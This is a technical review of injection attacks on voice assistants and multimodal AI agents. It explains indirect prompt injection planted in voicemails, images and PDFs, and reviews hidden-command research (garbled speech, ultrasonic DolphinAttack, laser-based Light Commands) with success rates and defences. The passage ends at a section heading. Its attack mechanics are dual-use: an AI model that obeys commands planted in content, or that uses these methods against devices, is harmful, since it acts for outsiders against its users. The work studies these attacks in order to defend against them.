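# Injection attacks through audio, images and documents on multimodal AI agents

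## How an agent receives instructions through sound, pictures and documents

An injection attack on an AI system plants instructions in its input so that the system acts for an attacker instead of its user. Researchers demonstrated such attacks against speech assistants from the mid-2010s, when phones could already place calls or open web pages by voice command. Since 2023 they have also demonstrated them against multimodal agents, which are AI systems that take in sound, images or documents as well as typed text and can act through tools such as email, a browser or payments.

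Both kinds of machine respond to speech, and a user may notice little difference between them. But the steps between microphone and action have changed, and so have the places where an attacker can insert malicious input and where a defender can look for it.

### One spoken request, two machines

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) describes the typical voice assistant of the time as three subsystems in sequence, which capture the voice, recognise the speech and execute the command. In the microphone, sound waves flex a thin membrane, which changes the capacitance between the membrane and a fixed plate and so produces an electrical signal. An amplifier boosts the signal, and a low-pass filter removes frequencies above 20 kHz, roughly the upper limit of human hearing. A converter then samples the rest, typically 44,100 times a second, and software discards stretches too faint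 to contain recognisable speech.

A voice assistant accepts commands only after the user says a wake word or presses a key. Zhang and colleagues reported that Siri accepted "Hey Siri" only from the person who had trained it, whereas an Amazon Echo accepted "Alexa" from anyone who spoke clearly and loudly enough. Once awake, a typical system recognized commands from any speaker, so even a phone that checked its owner's voice did so only for the wake word.

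A speech recogniser turns a spoken command into text by cutting the signal into frames of about 20 milliseconds and extracting features from each, a few numbers that capture the dominant frequencies. A model built in advance matches these features to likely words, and a last step ranks the candidate texts using grammar rules and similar evidence. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra et al., 2016) describes this procedure and points out that voice is vulnerable because it is a broadcast channel, open to anyone who can make a sound near the device.

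The output is a line of text, which the execution subsystem compares with commands the manufacturer has defined. "Call 1234567890" matches one of them, so the phone dials the number. An attacker who got a command through could do real damage, such as opening a malicious website or starting a call that lets a stranger listen in, but could use only the commands the manufacturer had defined.

A newer agent can handle the same request in more than one way. The most conservative design keeps the recogniser and passes its transcript to a language model. Yang, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) call this cascaded integration in *When Large Language Models Meet Speech*. It is easy to build, but recognition errors are passed to the language model, each stage adds delay, and the transcript leaves out tone of voice and background sound.

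A large audio-language model takes in sound directly, without a transcript. Language models process text as tokens, which are short units of text, and represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, so sound must be put into a compatible form. Chen, Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026).

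With **discrete tokens**, software extracts features from the sound and replaces each stretch with the closest entry in a fixed codebook. The model's vocabulary gains an entry for every code, so the model receives sound as a sequence of tokens, just as it receives text.

**Continuous features** are vectors that aren't restricted to a fixed set. An acoustic encoder, often taken from an existing speech recogniser, produces about 50 to 100 of them for each second of sound. An adapter then condenses them and projects them into the same numerical space as the vectors for words. *The WER Trap* (2026) lists Qwen-Audio, Step-Audio and SALMONN as models of this type.

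A **mixed design** feeds the model both forms together, to get the compactness of the codes and the acoustic detail of the features.

Sound codes are compact but less precise, according to *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features* (2025), while continuous features keep fine acoustic and temporal detail. Yang and colleagues rank text as the easiest form for people to interpret, followed by audio tokens and then continuous vectors. This matters for security because a reviewer can read a transcript but not a vector. AudioHijack, an attack that hides instructions in ordinary recordings, also works on models that convert sound to codes, so coarse codes don't reliably remove subtle tampering.

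A model with tools responds to the phone call by generating a tool call, a structured line that names a function and fills in its arguments, and the surrounding software runs it. The developer still decides which tools exist, but the model writes the arguments and can use several tools in succession, so a successful attacker is no longer limited to a list of set phrases.

OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes three designs, all in current use. In the first, a single model interprets the audio, decides what to do and replies in speech. In the second, called GPT-Live, a live model handles the conversation and delegates reasoning and tool use to a separate backend. The third is the older chain of speech-to-text, agent and text-to-speech, which OpenAI recommends when a developer wants to inspect the text between stages, for instance to run policy checks before the agent responds.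 According to OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, the single-model design has no intermediate speech-to-text step, which reduces delay and gives the model more information about tone and inflection.

### Pictures and documents

Images go through a similar conversion. The service shrinks any image that exceeds the model's limits and divides the result into small squares, which a visual encoder turns into vectors that join the words in the input. According to *Vision*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, the squares are 28 by 28 pixels for Claude models. The same page lists the size of a 4K image (3840×2160 pixels) after shrinking as 1456×819 for models with the standard limit, about one-seventh of the original pixels, and 2576×1449 for newer Claude models, a little under half.

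The service may also shrink an image even when both sides are within the length limit. In an example from Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a scanned A4 page of 1075×1520 pixels meets that limit but is reduced to 924×1307, because it needs 2,145 squares and a standard-tier model accepts 1,568. Developers can ask the service to reject oversized images instead of resizing them, and Anthropic's rule is to reject oversized screenshots that an agent takes while operating a computer or browser. OpenAI also resizes images and processes them in patches.

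Anthropic's system converts each PDF page into an image, extracts the page's text, and gives the model both, according to the company's *PDF support*. Other systems may use only the extracted text or only the page image. The text is extracted from what the file stores, while the image shows how the page looks when drawn, and the PDF format does not require the two to match. The option to reject images instead of resizing them does not apply to PDF pages, because Anthropic's servers draw them at dimensions the developer does not control.

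### The user, the agent and the outsider

A user gives an agent a voicemail recording and asks for a summary. The caller talks about a delivery, then tells any assistant listening to forward the user's bank statements to an outside address.

The user's request came through the **command channel**, where the user gives orders, and the recording came through the **content channel**, which carries material for the agent to process. A human secretary would mention the caller's strange order in the summary without acting on it. If the agent sends the bank statements, it has followed an **indirect prompt injection**, which is a set of instructions that a third party planted in material the system processes for its user.

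David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. The model only predicts the next token from everything that came before it. In his example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the system to approve it. Language models have no equivalent of the strict separation a database can keep between queries and stored values, and David C thinks they may never get one.

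Sound makes it even harder to separate commands from content. Chen and colleagues point out that in a voice conversation a single audio input can hold the user's instruction, the material to analyse, or both. "Command" and "content" therefore describe the role a piece of input plays, not the channel it arrives through. An online meeting is the clearest case, since an assistant that listens in receives every participant's voice in the same way. Chen and colleagues also list recordings and videos that users upload, and files that self-hosted agents such as OpenClaw fetch on their own from web pages and messages, which a human may never play.

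Older assistants had little beyond a command channel, so an outsider had to break into it and impersonate the user. **Liveness detection**, which tests whether speech comes from a person present or from a loudspeaker, makes sense as a defence for that channel, but it would reject every voicemail because voicemails are recordings.

Injection is easy to confuse with a **jailbreak**, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules and no third party is involved. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), distinguishes the two by who the attacker is and what the attacker controls. In a jailbreak the attacker is the system's primary user, while in indirect injection the attacker controls outside resources, such as documents or web pages, that the model will later take in. Chen and colleagues class jailbreaks as a form of *direct* prompt injection, but they make the same division between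 user and third party.

Someone who jailbreaks a model writes the whole input and has nobody to hide from. An outside attacker controls only the recording, picture or document, usually cannot know what the user will ask about it, and may have to avoid alerting a user who is listening. But the outsider has an advantage, as Chen and colleagues note, because the resulting behaviour can comply with the model's safety policies. Forwarding a document is an ordinary task for an agent, so training a model to refuse harmful requests offers only limited help against a harmless-looking instruction that comes from the wrong person.

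Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a **white-box** attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights. In a **black-box** attack, the attacker can only observe the model's behaviour. Many developers publish their models, so an attacker who lacks access to a commercial service's internals can prepare an attack on a related published model and then try it on the service.

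### Where human and machine perception part

Anyone who played the voicemail in the example would hear the order. The attack works because the user asked for a summary to avoid playing it. A **perception-level attack** goes further by exploiting a difference between what a person perceives in a signal and what the machine extracts from it. Such a difference can arise at four points in the pipelines above.

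The sensor is the earliest point where an instruction can enter. Engineers design microphones for the range of human hearing, but the circuits do not respond in exact proportion to the incoming sound. Zhang and colleagues show that this distortion can turn ultrasound into audible-range signals, so a phone can record a voice that nobody in the room can hear.

*Preprocessing* comes next and includes filtering, resampling and resizing. Google's *Audio understanding*, the guide to sound input for the Gemini models, states that the service downsamples audio and merges all channels into one, so the model receives a slightly different signal from the one a person hears through stereo headphones. The difference can be much larger with pictures, where text can appear only after the service shrinks the image.

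The *encoder* reduces the signal to features. The features a machine uses to recognise a word may differ from those a human listener relies on. An attacker can therefore remove the features people need while keeping enough for the machine to recognise the word, or add small changes that people ignore but that alter the encoder's output.

*File parsing* applies mainly to documents. Software may extract text from the file that a person viewing the rendered page cannot see.

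A **text-based guard** is a filter, classifier or warning that works on words, whether typed, transcribed or read from an image. It must sit after at least one of these points. This position works fairly well in a chained voice pipeline, because a command that sounded like noise to the user appears as plain words in the transcript, and the model receives the same transcript the guard checked.

Without the chain, the guard loses this position. According to OpenAI's technical reference, its Realtime models accept audio natively. A separate recognition model produces any transcript of the user's speech, which may differ from the main model's interpretation and may arrive before or after the response. Transcription is off by default, and OpenAI tells developers to treat it as guidance "rather than precisely what the model heard". A guard that depends on such a transcript can fail because the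 recogniser misses an instruction that the main model picks up, or because the warning comes after the agent has acted.

Images and documents raise the same difficulty. A guard that looks for text in the original picture examines a different picture from the shrunken one the model receives, and a guard that checks only a PDF's extracted text misses words that exist only in the page image. These gaps are an argument for a **channel-level defence**, which checks the signal or its source before considering its meaning. Such a check can run before the encoder, or even at the sensor, but it cannot detect a malicious order in a clear and genuine recording.

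### How researchers measure attacks and detectors

The **attack success rate** is the share of trials in which the system does what the attacker wanted, but studies define success differently. Carlini and colleagues counted how often a phone correctly interpreted a distorted command, which for one wake phrase happened in 38 of 40 trials, or 95 percent. Chen and colleagues counted how often a model's response showed the misbehaviour the attacker chose. The rates from these two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

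Detectors need other measures because they can both miss attacks and flag harmless inputs. For example, a detector might give each of ten test voicemails a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The five that contain attacks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones score 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The operator picks a threshold and blocks every voicemail that scores above it.

| Threshold | Attacks missed | Harmless voicemails flagged |
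|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.45 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The right-hand column gives the **false positive rate**, the share of harmless inputs that the detector wrongly flags. At a threshold of 0.45, the false positive rate and the share of attacks missed are both 20 percent, so the detector's **equal error rate** is 20 percent. The **AUC** does not depend on a threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of an attack and a harmless voicemail in which the attack has the higher score. Here that is 22 of 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

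Suppose also that the unprotected agent obeys every attack except the one that scored 0.5, so the attack success rate is 80 percent. A threshold of 0.45 blocks every attack except the voicemail that scored 0.3. This lowers the success rate to 20 percent, but the threshold also blocks one in five harmless messages.

A detector that blocks a fifth of a user's voicemail would be impractical, and even one that does very well in laboratory tests can raise too many false alarms in use, because attacks are rare. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, a service that handles 2,000 harmless recordings a day would raise about 20 false alarms daily, quite possibly on days with no attacks. These scores also depend on which attacks the researchers tried. An **adaptive attacker**, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, may find a recording that scores 0.1 and still works.

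## Hidden Voice Commands (2016): speech that people hear as noise

In April 2017 Burger King released a 15-second television advertisement that ended with an actor in a restaurant uniform asking, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Google Home speakers near a television responded by reading out the first line of Wikipedia's article on the Whopper. Burger King intended this and had not involved Google, as Kell (2017) reported in *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*.

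The advertisement stopped working after about three hours. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *New Burger King ad triggers viewers Google Home devices* (2017), speakers then lit up at the question but didn't answer it. That night Burger King aired versions with altered audio, which the company said triggered the speakers again. Wikipedia users had meanwhile begun editing the article, adding cyanide to the ingredients, so strangers could control what the speakers answered as well as what they were asked.

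An accident in San Diego had exposed the same weakness three months earlier. A television presenter, commenting on a six-year-old who had ordered a doll's house through an Amazon Echo, repeated the order on air. Echo devices in some viewers' homes reportedly tried to order one too (BBC, *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment*). The fact-checking site Snopes (2017) found no confirmed purchases and noted that viewers would still have had to say "yes" to confirm an order.

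A wake word shows that somebody is addressing the device, but not that this person is allowed to. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called this a basic flaw in the architecture: "it is not simply the owner that activates the device". His group had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to examine such devices, but the agency declined to investigate, as Roberts (2017) reported in *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home*.

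*Why Your Echo Won't Perk Up During Amazon's Super Bowl Ad* (Stone, 2018) describes how Amazon used acoustic fingerprints to tell its own advertisements from a customer's speech. For broadcasts it had not anticipated, the company said its servers could detect a match, create a fingerprint on the fly and keep 80 to 90 percent of devices from responding. This defence suits broadcasts because one recording reaches many devices at once. It would not work against a sound played to a single phone, because the servers would have nothing to match it with. Google did not explain how it blocked the Burger King advertisement, but a change to the audio was enough to get past the block.

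### Keeping only what the recogniser uses

Anyone in the room could hear what the Burger King actor was asking and could interrupt. Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues looked for a way around that safeguard in *Cocaine Noodles* (2015). The paper is named after a phrase that Google's assistant often mistook for "OK Google".

The attack software took an ordinary spoken command, extracted the features a speech recogniser uses, and built a new sound from those features alone, with noise in place of the lost detail. If it removed enough detail, but not too much, people heard something garbled while a phone still recognised the command.

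Vaidya and colleagues played garbled voice commands to one Samsung phone in a quiet room, from loudspeakers 30 cm away. Every command they had selected activated its function. More than 95 percent of paid listeners transcribed the original "OK Google" perfectly, but for the garbled version they wrote things like "cookie coo coo" and "I can't go back". Longer commands were easier for listeners to work out, probably because the context gave clues, and more listeners recognised Facebook's address than that of xkcd, a less popular website. The team worried that someone could play such commands through a loudspeaker in a lift, where passengers would hear an odd electronic noise and ignore it while their phones sent text messages to a number that charges the sender.

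Smart speakers can also detect a wake word where people hear none, even without an attack. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) describes a test of 11 smart speakers for accidental triggers. Two reviewers had to confirm independently that the audio contained neither the wake word nor a related word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa".

### What phones accepted and what listeners understood

"Hidden Voice Commands", by Carlini and colleagues together with all four researchers from the 2015 paper, repeated the attack a year later under harder conditions. In this black-box attack, the attacker plays candidate sounds to the recogniser, reads the transcripts, and adjusts the distortion until the recogniser still recognises the command but a person no longer does. The attacker does all of this beforehand, so the victim hears only the finished recording.

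In a conference room, the team played the commands through loudspeakers about three metres from a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both running Google's speech recogniser. Ceiling speakers played background noise from a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and an applauding audience. In the main comparison, the commands were 15 decibels louder than this noise.

The listeners were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They earned a bonus for each correct transcription and could replay the clips, so they probably did better than a phone's owner would after hearing a strange noise once. No worker heard both versions of the same command. Four authors judged whether each transcription kept the command's meaning, without knowing which version the worker had heard.

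| Command | Phones, ordinary version | Phones, obfuscated version | Listeners, ordinary version | Listeners, obfuscated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attack worked best on "OK Google". Phones accepted the obfuscated version in two more of the 40 trials than the ordinary one, a difference too small to be meaningful. Listeners' transcriptions of the obfuscated version kept the meaning only about a quarter as often. The obfuscated airplane-mode command was equally hard for people to understand, but the phones also missed it more than half the time.

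Phones accepted the distorted "Call 911" command in only 16 of 40 trials, and listeners understood it slightly more often than the undistorted version. Carlini and colleagues had chosen the recording because they believed it was unintelligible. They attribute the mistake to priming, the effect of already knowing what a recording says, and suggest that the phrase may also be very familiar to Americans. Priming normally makes garbled speech easier to understand, so it is odd that they overestimated how hard the recording was to understand. Either way, attackers are poor judges of whether strangers will understand their recordings. Carlini and colleagues note that several rounds of testing on new listeners would have caught the problem, and that any attacker could arrange them.

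Better testing would help an attacker discard bad recordings, but the result also suggests a limit of the method, since distortion doesn't necessarily impair human understanding more than machine recognition. These recognisers use features that partly imitate human hearing, so a sound that preserves those features also preserves some of what people use to understand speech, and a listener who knows a phrase well can fill in the rest. An attacker also needs to hide the whole sequence, because disguising "OK Google" is of little use if everyone in the room understands the command that follows.

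The phones also failed to identify speech when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away, or when the command was less than 5 decibels louder than the background. In quieter conditions, they often transcribed at least 80 percent of obfuscated commands correctly. The 3.5-metre limit rules out an attack from across the street with an ordinary loudspeaker, but not one from a speaker in an office ceiling or a video playing on a nearby phone.

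The team's white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, hid commands much better. The team computed a new sound instead of altering a recording, so that Sphinx would match it to the right sequence of speech sounds. They made each speech sound far shorter than in human speech because Sphinx could still recognise it at that speed and people could not. Sphinx recognised the result in 82 of 100 plays, while only 1 of 377 transcriptions by listeners kept the meaning. When the researchers placed such a command between two clearly spoken sentences, only 24 percent of listeners tried to transcribe it.

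The conditions were also much easier for the attacker, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone and almost no background noise in the room. The command took 32 hours to generate, but an attacker would have to do that only once, since the same file keeps working on the same loudspeaker. The result does not show that a commercial assistant would accept such sounds.

In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) questioned the claim that people cannot understand these commands at all. Transcription is a demanding test, because someone who can't write down a sentence may still notice that it is speech. Lepori and Firestone generated new commands with the same white-box method and gave listeners two options each time, so guessing would score 50 percent. Listeners correctly distinguished a command from the same clip played backwards 70.6 percent of the time, chose the right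 word to finish a familiar phrase 67.6 percent of the time, and solved simple sums 64.6 percent of the time.

These listeners knew that the clips might contain hidden English and could replay them, so someone distracted by cooking dinner would presumably do worse. Still, the scores suggest that people can hear more than noise in such sounds, and an owner could become suspicious and check the phone without understanding the command.

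### Warning the user, or asking

In 2016 Carlini and colleagues knew of no device that defended against hidden commands, so they examined several possible defences. The simplest is to notify the user with a beep, a vibration or a flashing light whenever the device accepts a command. The signal is short and people give voice commands fairly rarely, so it hardly interrupts them.

Notification works only if the owner is nearby, notices the signal, understands it and can still undo the action. A text message to a premium-rate number is hard to undo. An attacker might also try to conceal the signal, but cancelling a beep with an opposing sound wave is nearly impossible because the cancellation would have to work at both of the owner's ears and at the device's microphone. Covering the signal with loud noise is easier, and Vaidya and colleagues had already suggested this for an assistant's spoken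 reply, but a sudden loud noise also attracts attention.

Carlini and colleagues thought the bigger problem was that users would get used to notifications. Earlier studies had found that computer users ignore security warnings, and the team saw little reason to think they would pay more attention to a beep that sounds after every legitimate command. A notification can also come too late to stop a command, even if everyone notices it. In the case of the Burger King advertisement, the speakers responded aloud only after they had carried out the request.

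A device can instead ask for confirmation before it acts. A confirmation box on a screen would work, but it would remove the hands-free operation that makes voice control useful. A spoken "yes" is more convenient, and it probably helped in San Diego, where the presenter did not intend to complete a purchase. But an attacker who expects the question can add an obfuscated "yes" to the recording. The device therefore has to ask a different question each time, one that is easy for a person to answer and hard for a machine.

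Carlini and colleagues considered having users confirm commands by solving an audio CAPTCHA, a clip of distorted digits or letters that the user must repeat. Because solving one for every command would be tedious, they suggested it only for commands that are damaging or hard to undo. The method assumes that people understand distorted speech better than machines do, whereas hidden commands work because machines can recognise some distorted speech that people can't. The assumption already failed in the team's tests, where Google's recogniser perfectly transcribed more than half of the 50 challenges from one popular service and more than two-thirds of the 50 from another. They expected good puzzles to become even harder to design as recognisers improved. Asking users to confirm commands, without a CAPTCHA, remains a common safeguard in today's agents.

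### Rejecting the sound

The remaining proposals try to stop a hidden command without involving the user. One is to accept only the owner's voice. Price (2017), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, also suggested this in *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy*, but cautioned that it would give companies voice prints, another way to identify individuals.

Carlini and colleagues had practical doubts about verifying the speaker's voice. Owners may switch the check off if it sometimes rejects them, and a shared device such as an Echo would have to recognize every member of the household. An attacker with recordings of the owner might also imitate the owner's voice. Earlier researchers had imitated President George W. Bush using as little as ten minutes of his speech. The team left open whether an obfuscated command could also imitate the right voice.

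The researchers tested a filter that randomly discards part of the audio before recognition. This affects obfuscated commands more than ordinary speech because they have already lost most of their spare detail. When the filter kept 80 percent of the audio, the share of obfuscated sentences that Google's recogniser transcribed correctly fell from 41.7 to 7.5 percent, but accuracy on ordinary speech also dropped by about 14 percent, which the team considered too much. Keeping 92 percent of the audio reduced ordinary accuracy by only about 1 percent, but the recogniser still transcribed 26.6 percent of the obfuscated sentences correctly, almost two-thirds of the original rate. The paper's summary therefore overstates how effectively filters can be tuned to stop hidden commands.

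The most successful defence was a **classifier**, a small statistical model that labels each command as ordinary or obfuscated from measurements such as how the sound's energy varies and spreads across frequencies. Carlini and colleagues trained it on recordings of American English speakers and obfuscated versions of the same recordings, with background noise added to both. It detected 99.8 percent of the obfuscated commands and wrongly rejected 0.2 percent of the valid ones. It requires no action from users, who normally don't notice it.

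That result comes from tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine. The test recordings are new to the model, but they were made by the same procedure as the training recordings. In a harder test, the classifier flagged 69.3 percent of 51 commands from the white-box attack, which had played no part in training. On 569 recordings of people with various regional accents, the false positive rate was 0.8 percent, which is still low but four times the earlier figure. The extra errors would fall on people whose speech differs from the training data.

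The classifier was not tested against an adaptive attacker. The white-box commands were new to it, but the team had designed them to be unintelligible to people and recognisable to Sphinx, and had not tried to evade the classifier. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might engineer commands that survive the filter and defeat the classifier, for instance by keeping more of the character of normal speech. They left such attacks to later research, so the 99.8 percent figure measures how well the classifier detects one known method of distortion.

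The classifier defense also depends on malicious commands sounding distorted. The Burger King actor spoke clearly, so a classifier trained to accept clear human speech would probably not have rejected the advertisement. Liveness detection looks for signs of a loudspeaker, so it could in principle catch both clear and garbled recordings.

Carlini and colleagues expected attackers to keep an advantage as long as people and machines process speech differently. Their white-box commands sounded like white noise, which a listener might find strange. They left open whether a working command could sound like music.

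## DolphinAttack (2017): commands carried on ultrasound

In DolphinAttack, Zhang and colleagues moved ordinary spoken commands to frequencies above 20 kHz, which humans cannot hear. Phones, smart speakers and a car still recorded the commands as speech and acted on them. This makes the attack harder to notice than garbled commands, which people in the room can still hear.

The attack works because the ultrasound turns back into a voice signal before it reaches the phone's low-pass filter. Otherwise, the filter should remove it, and any ultrasound that got through would not resemble a voice closely enough for a speech recogniser to detect one.

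### How squaring brings the voice back

An ideal microphone produces a signal exactly proportional to the incoming sound, so a 25 kHz tone comes out as a 25 kHz tone. Real microphones and amplifiers deviate from this slightly, and more so when the sound is strong. Zhang and colleagues model the deviation with a squared term:

output = A·s + B·s²

Here, s is the incoming signal, A is the ordinary gain, and B sets the size of the distortion. For everyday sounds, the second term is much smaller than the first.

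Squaring creates frequencies that the input did not contain. Song and Mittal, who developed the same kind of attack independently at Princeton, give a simple example in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017). If a loudspeaker plays tones of 25 and 30 kHz together, the squared term contains their difference, 5 kHz, along with several much higher frequencies. The filter removes everything except the 5 kHz tone, so the recording contains a whistle that nobody in the room heard.

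To transmit a chosen sound, the attacker makes the strength of an ultrasonic tone follow that sound, as AM radio does with a radio wave. Call the chosen sound m and the ultrasonic tone, known as the carrier, c. The loudspeaker plays

s = (1 + m)·c

All of this signal lies close to the carrier's frequency, so people can't hear it, and the A·s part of the output stays up there too. The squared part behaves differently. The square of a cosine wave is one half plus a wave at twice the frequency, which gives

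B·s² = B/2 + B·m + (B/2)·m² + (components near twice the carrier frequency)

The filter removes A·s and the components near twice the carrier frequency, but it lets B·m through because m is audible sound. The constant B/2 produces no sound. If m is a single tone, the recording contains that tone and a fainter one an octave higher, which comes from m².

Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with a 2 kHz tone, which reappeared in the output of both types of microphone they tested. Speech mixes many tones, so they also compared recordings of the word "Hey". Ordinary playback scored 3.1 on a measure of distortion and the ultrasonic version scored 7.6, both below 8, the usual limit for speech recognition.

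### Sixteen devices, from 2 to 175 centimetres

DolphinAttack tested the attack on 16 models of phone, watch, tablet, computer, smart speaker and car, which together ran seven speech recognition systems. An attack counted as successful only if the device transcribed every word correctly.

The maximum attack distance ranged from 2 to 175 cm and depended heavily on the hardware. An iPhone 4s accepted a command from 175 cm away and an iPhone 6s from only 4 cm, although both ran Siri. Only the iPhone 4s, the Amazon Echo and the Apple Watch accepted a full command from more than a metre away. Eight other models needed the loudspeaker within 31 cm. The iPhone 6 Plus never transcribed a command and woke up only at 2 cm. For most of these devices, an attacker would have had to hide a loudspeaker on the victim's desk or pass very close by.

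Noise reduced the success rate further, as tests on an Apple Watch with recorded background sounds showed.

| Simulated setting | Noise level | "Hey Siri" recognised | "Turn on airplane mode" recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 55–65 dB | 100% | 100% |
| Café | 65–75 dB | 100% | 80% |
| Street | 75–85 dB | 90% | 30% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two phrases to length, since a single misheard word can spoil a command.

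Siri's check of the owner's voice offered limited protection. After the team trained Siri on one synthetic voice, 35 of 89 other synthetic voices also woke it.

Song and Mittal achieved a longer range in a closed meeting room. Their command worked in all 50 trials on an Android phone 3 metres away and in 40 of 50 on an Amazon Echo 2 metres away. At the same loudspeaker power, the attack had a shorter range on the Echo, which they attributed to the plastic covering its microphone.

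### A false reading from an honest sensor

Recordings of the 2016 commands sound garbled, but a recording of an ultrasonic command contains fairly normal speech, because the microphone has already converted the ultrasound to audible frequencies. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, found that a speech recogniser transcribed such recordings about as accurately as human speech. They also considered removing the distortion from a suspicious command and checking whether its transcription changed, but dropped the idea because a cleaner version of the same words will always give the same text.

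An attacker's ultrasonic request for airplane mode produces the same line of text as the owner's spoken request, so a text-based guard cannot distinguish the two. It could block the attacker's command only by blocking that command for everyone, including the owner.

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, classify DolphinAttack as an **out-of-band signal injection**. Such an attack uses a signal that a sensor is not meant to measure, and makes the digital reading differ from what is physically there. Examples include aiming ultrasound at a microphone and infrared light at an ordinary camera. The Burger King advertisement doesn't meet the definition because it used audible speech, which microphones are meant to measure.

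Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point out that cryptography can secure the connection between two digital components but cannot authenticate the measurement. If a phone signed every recording to prove that its own microphone had made it, a recorded ultrasonic command would also carry a valid signature.

The attack needs a live microphone, because only its analogue hardware turns the ultrasound into speech. An ultrasonic command in an uploaded voicemail file never passes through that hardware, so an agent asked to summarise the file should find no speech there. But if someone plays the ultrasound at a microphone recording a meeting, the saved file will contain the command as audible words.

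### Longer range, ordinary loudspeakers and light

Turning up the volume to extend the range makes the command audible at the source, because loudspeakers distort strong ultrasound the same way microphones do. Roy and colleagues avoided this by dividing the signal among an array of small loudspeakers, each too quiet to make the command audible. On average, devices woke up in half of the attempts at 24 feet (about 7 metres). The attack worked from outside a house through open windows, but closed doors and windows stopped it.

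Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, removed the need for the attacker to be nearby. They used frequencies between 16 and 22 kHz, which ordinary loudspeakers can play but most people can't hear, although some young people may. An attacker can put the signal in an app, video or web page, and the victim's own loudspeaker plays it to the victim's phone or another device in the room. The range between two iPhones was only 3 cm, but a television reached one LG phone from 4.6 metres. Some compressed audio formats discard these high frequencies, which protected Siri devices but not those running Google's assistant or Alexa.

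Xia and colleagues also found that Siri's spoken replies have their own volume setting, which an inaudible command could turn down before the real attack began. The notifications that Carlini and colleagues considered in 2016 would therefore give little protection if they were spoken, because a voice command could silence them first.

Light can carry commands much further than ultrasound. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) aimed a light at a microphone's opening and varied its brightness to match a voice, and the microphone registered the variation as sound. Because light passes through windows, they could attack devices from outside a building. They describe using the method to open smart-locked doors and to unlock and start vehicles. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, give the range as 110 metres but note that the equipment is expensive and needs a clear line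 of sight.

A later poster on *Light Commands* reports successful attacks on more than 17 systems. It tentatively attributes them to a combination of photoelectric and photoacoustic effects inside the microphone, and concludes that manufacturers will need to consider new microphone designs. An ultrasound filter would not stop these attacks because they don't use ultrasound.

### Keeping ultrasound away from the amplifier

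A phone's existing filter acts too late, after the distortion has already produced the voice command. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed microphones that suppress ultrasound, which most mobile devices lacked at the time. They noted that the iPhone 6 Plus already resisted the attack well.

Xia and colleagues later investigated why. They explain that the iPhone 6 Plus's amplifier has a low gain, so sounds of normal strength don't make it distort. In their measurements, an iPhone X began to distort at 73 decibels, while the iPhone 6 Plus stayed linear up to 115. The low gain also made the phone worse at picking up speech. When the team played a softly spoken command from 50 cm away, the iPhone X woke up and recognized it every time. The iPhone 6 Plus woke up in 10 percent of trials and never recognized the command, and even at 20 cm it recognized nothing after the wake phrase. Xia and colleagues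 suspect that this is why Apple gave later iPhones a higher-gain amplifier.

The iPhone 6 Plus is therefore poor evidence for the proposed defence, because its microphone was less sensitive to sound in general, not just to ultrasound. A filter in front of the amplifier could in principle remove ultrasound and leave speech at full strength. According to *MetaGuardian* (2025), such filters can reduce the impact of these attacks, but modifying commercial microphones and attaching external filters both pose practical difficulties. Near-ultrasound is also harder to filter out, because part of its range lies below 20 kHz. Many recognisers don't use anything above 8 kHz, so a microphone used only for speech could have a filter with a lower cutoff, but people also use their phones to record music and video.

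Zhang and colleagues' other hardware proposal was an extra circuit, in front of the filter, to cancel the command. It would detect ultrasound whose strength varies like an AM signal, recover the voice from it, and subtract that voice from the recording. Genuine speech has no matching ultrasound, so the circuit would leave it unchanged. The team did not test this design.

Xia and colleagues used the same comparison in software to detect attacks. Their program checks whether the speech in a recording matches the pattern of the recording's high frequencies, which would mean that the speech came from those frequencies. It made no errors on 200 recordings of attacks and 100 of a person speaking. But all 300 recordings came from one phone model at a distance of 5 cm or less, and the team ran the test as a simulation because it could not modify the assistants.

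The program also needs the high frequencies to survive in the recording, which they often don't. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined three devices and found that two of them, including an iPhone 14 Pro, filter out near-ultrasound before any software can analyse it. The filter still lets the command through, but it removes the best evidence of where the command came from.

### Looking for traces in the audible range

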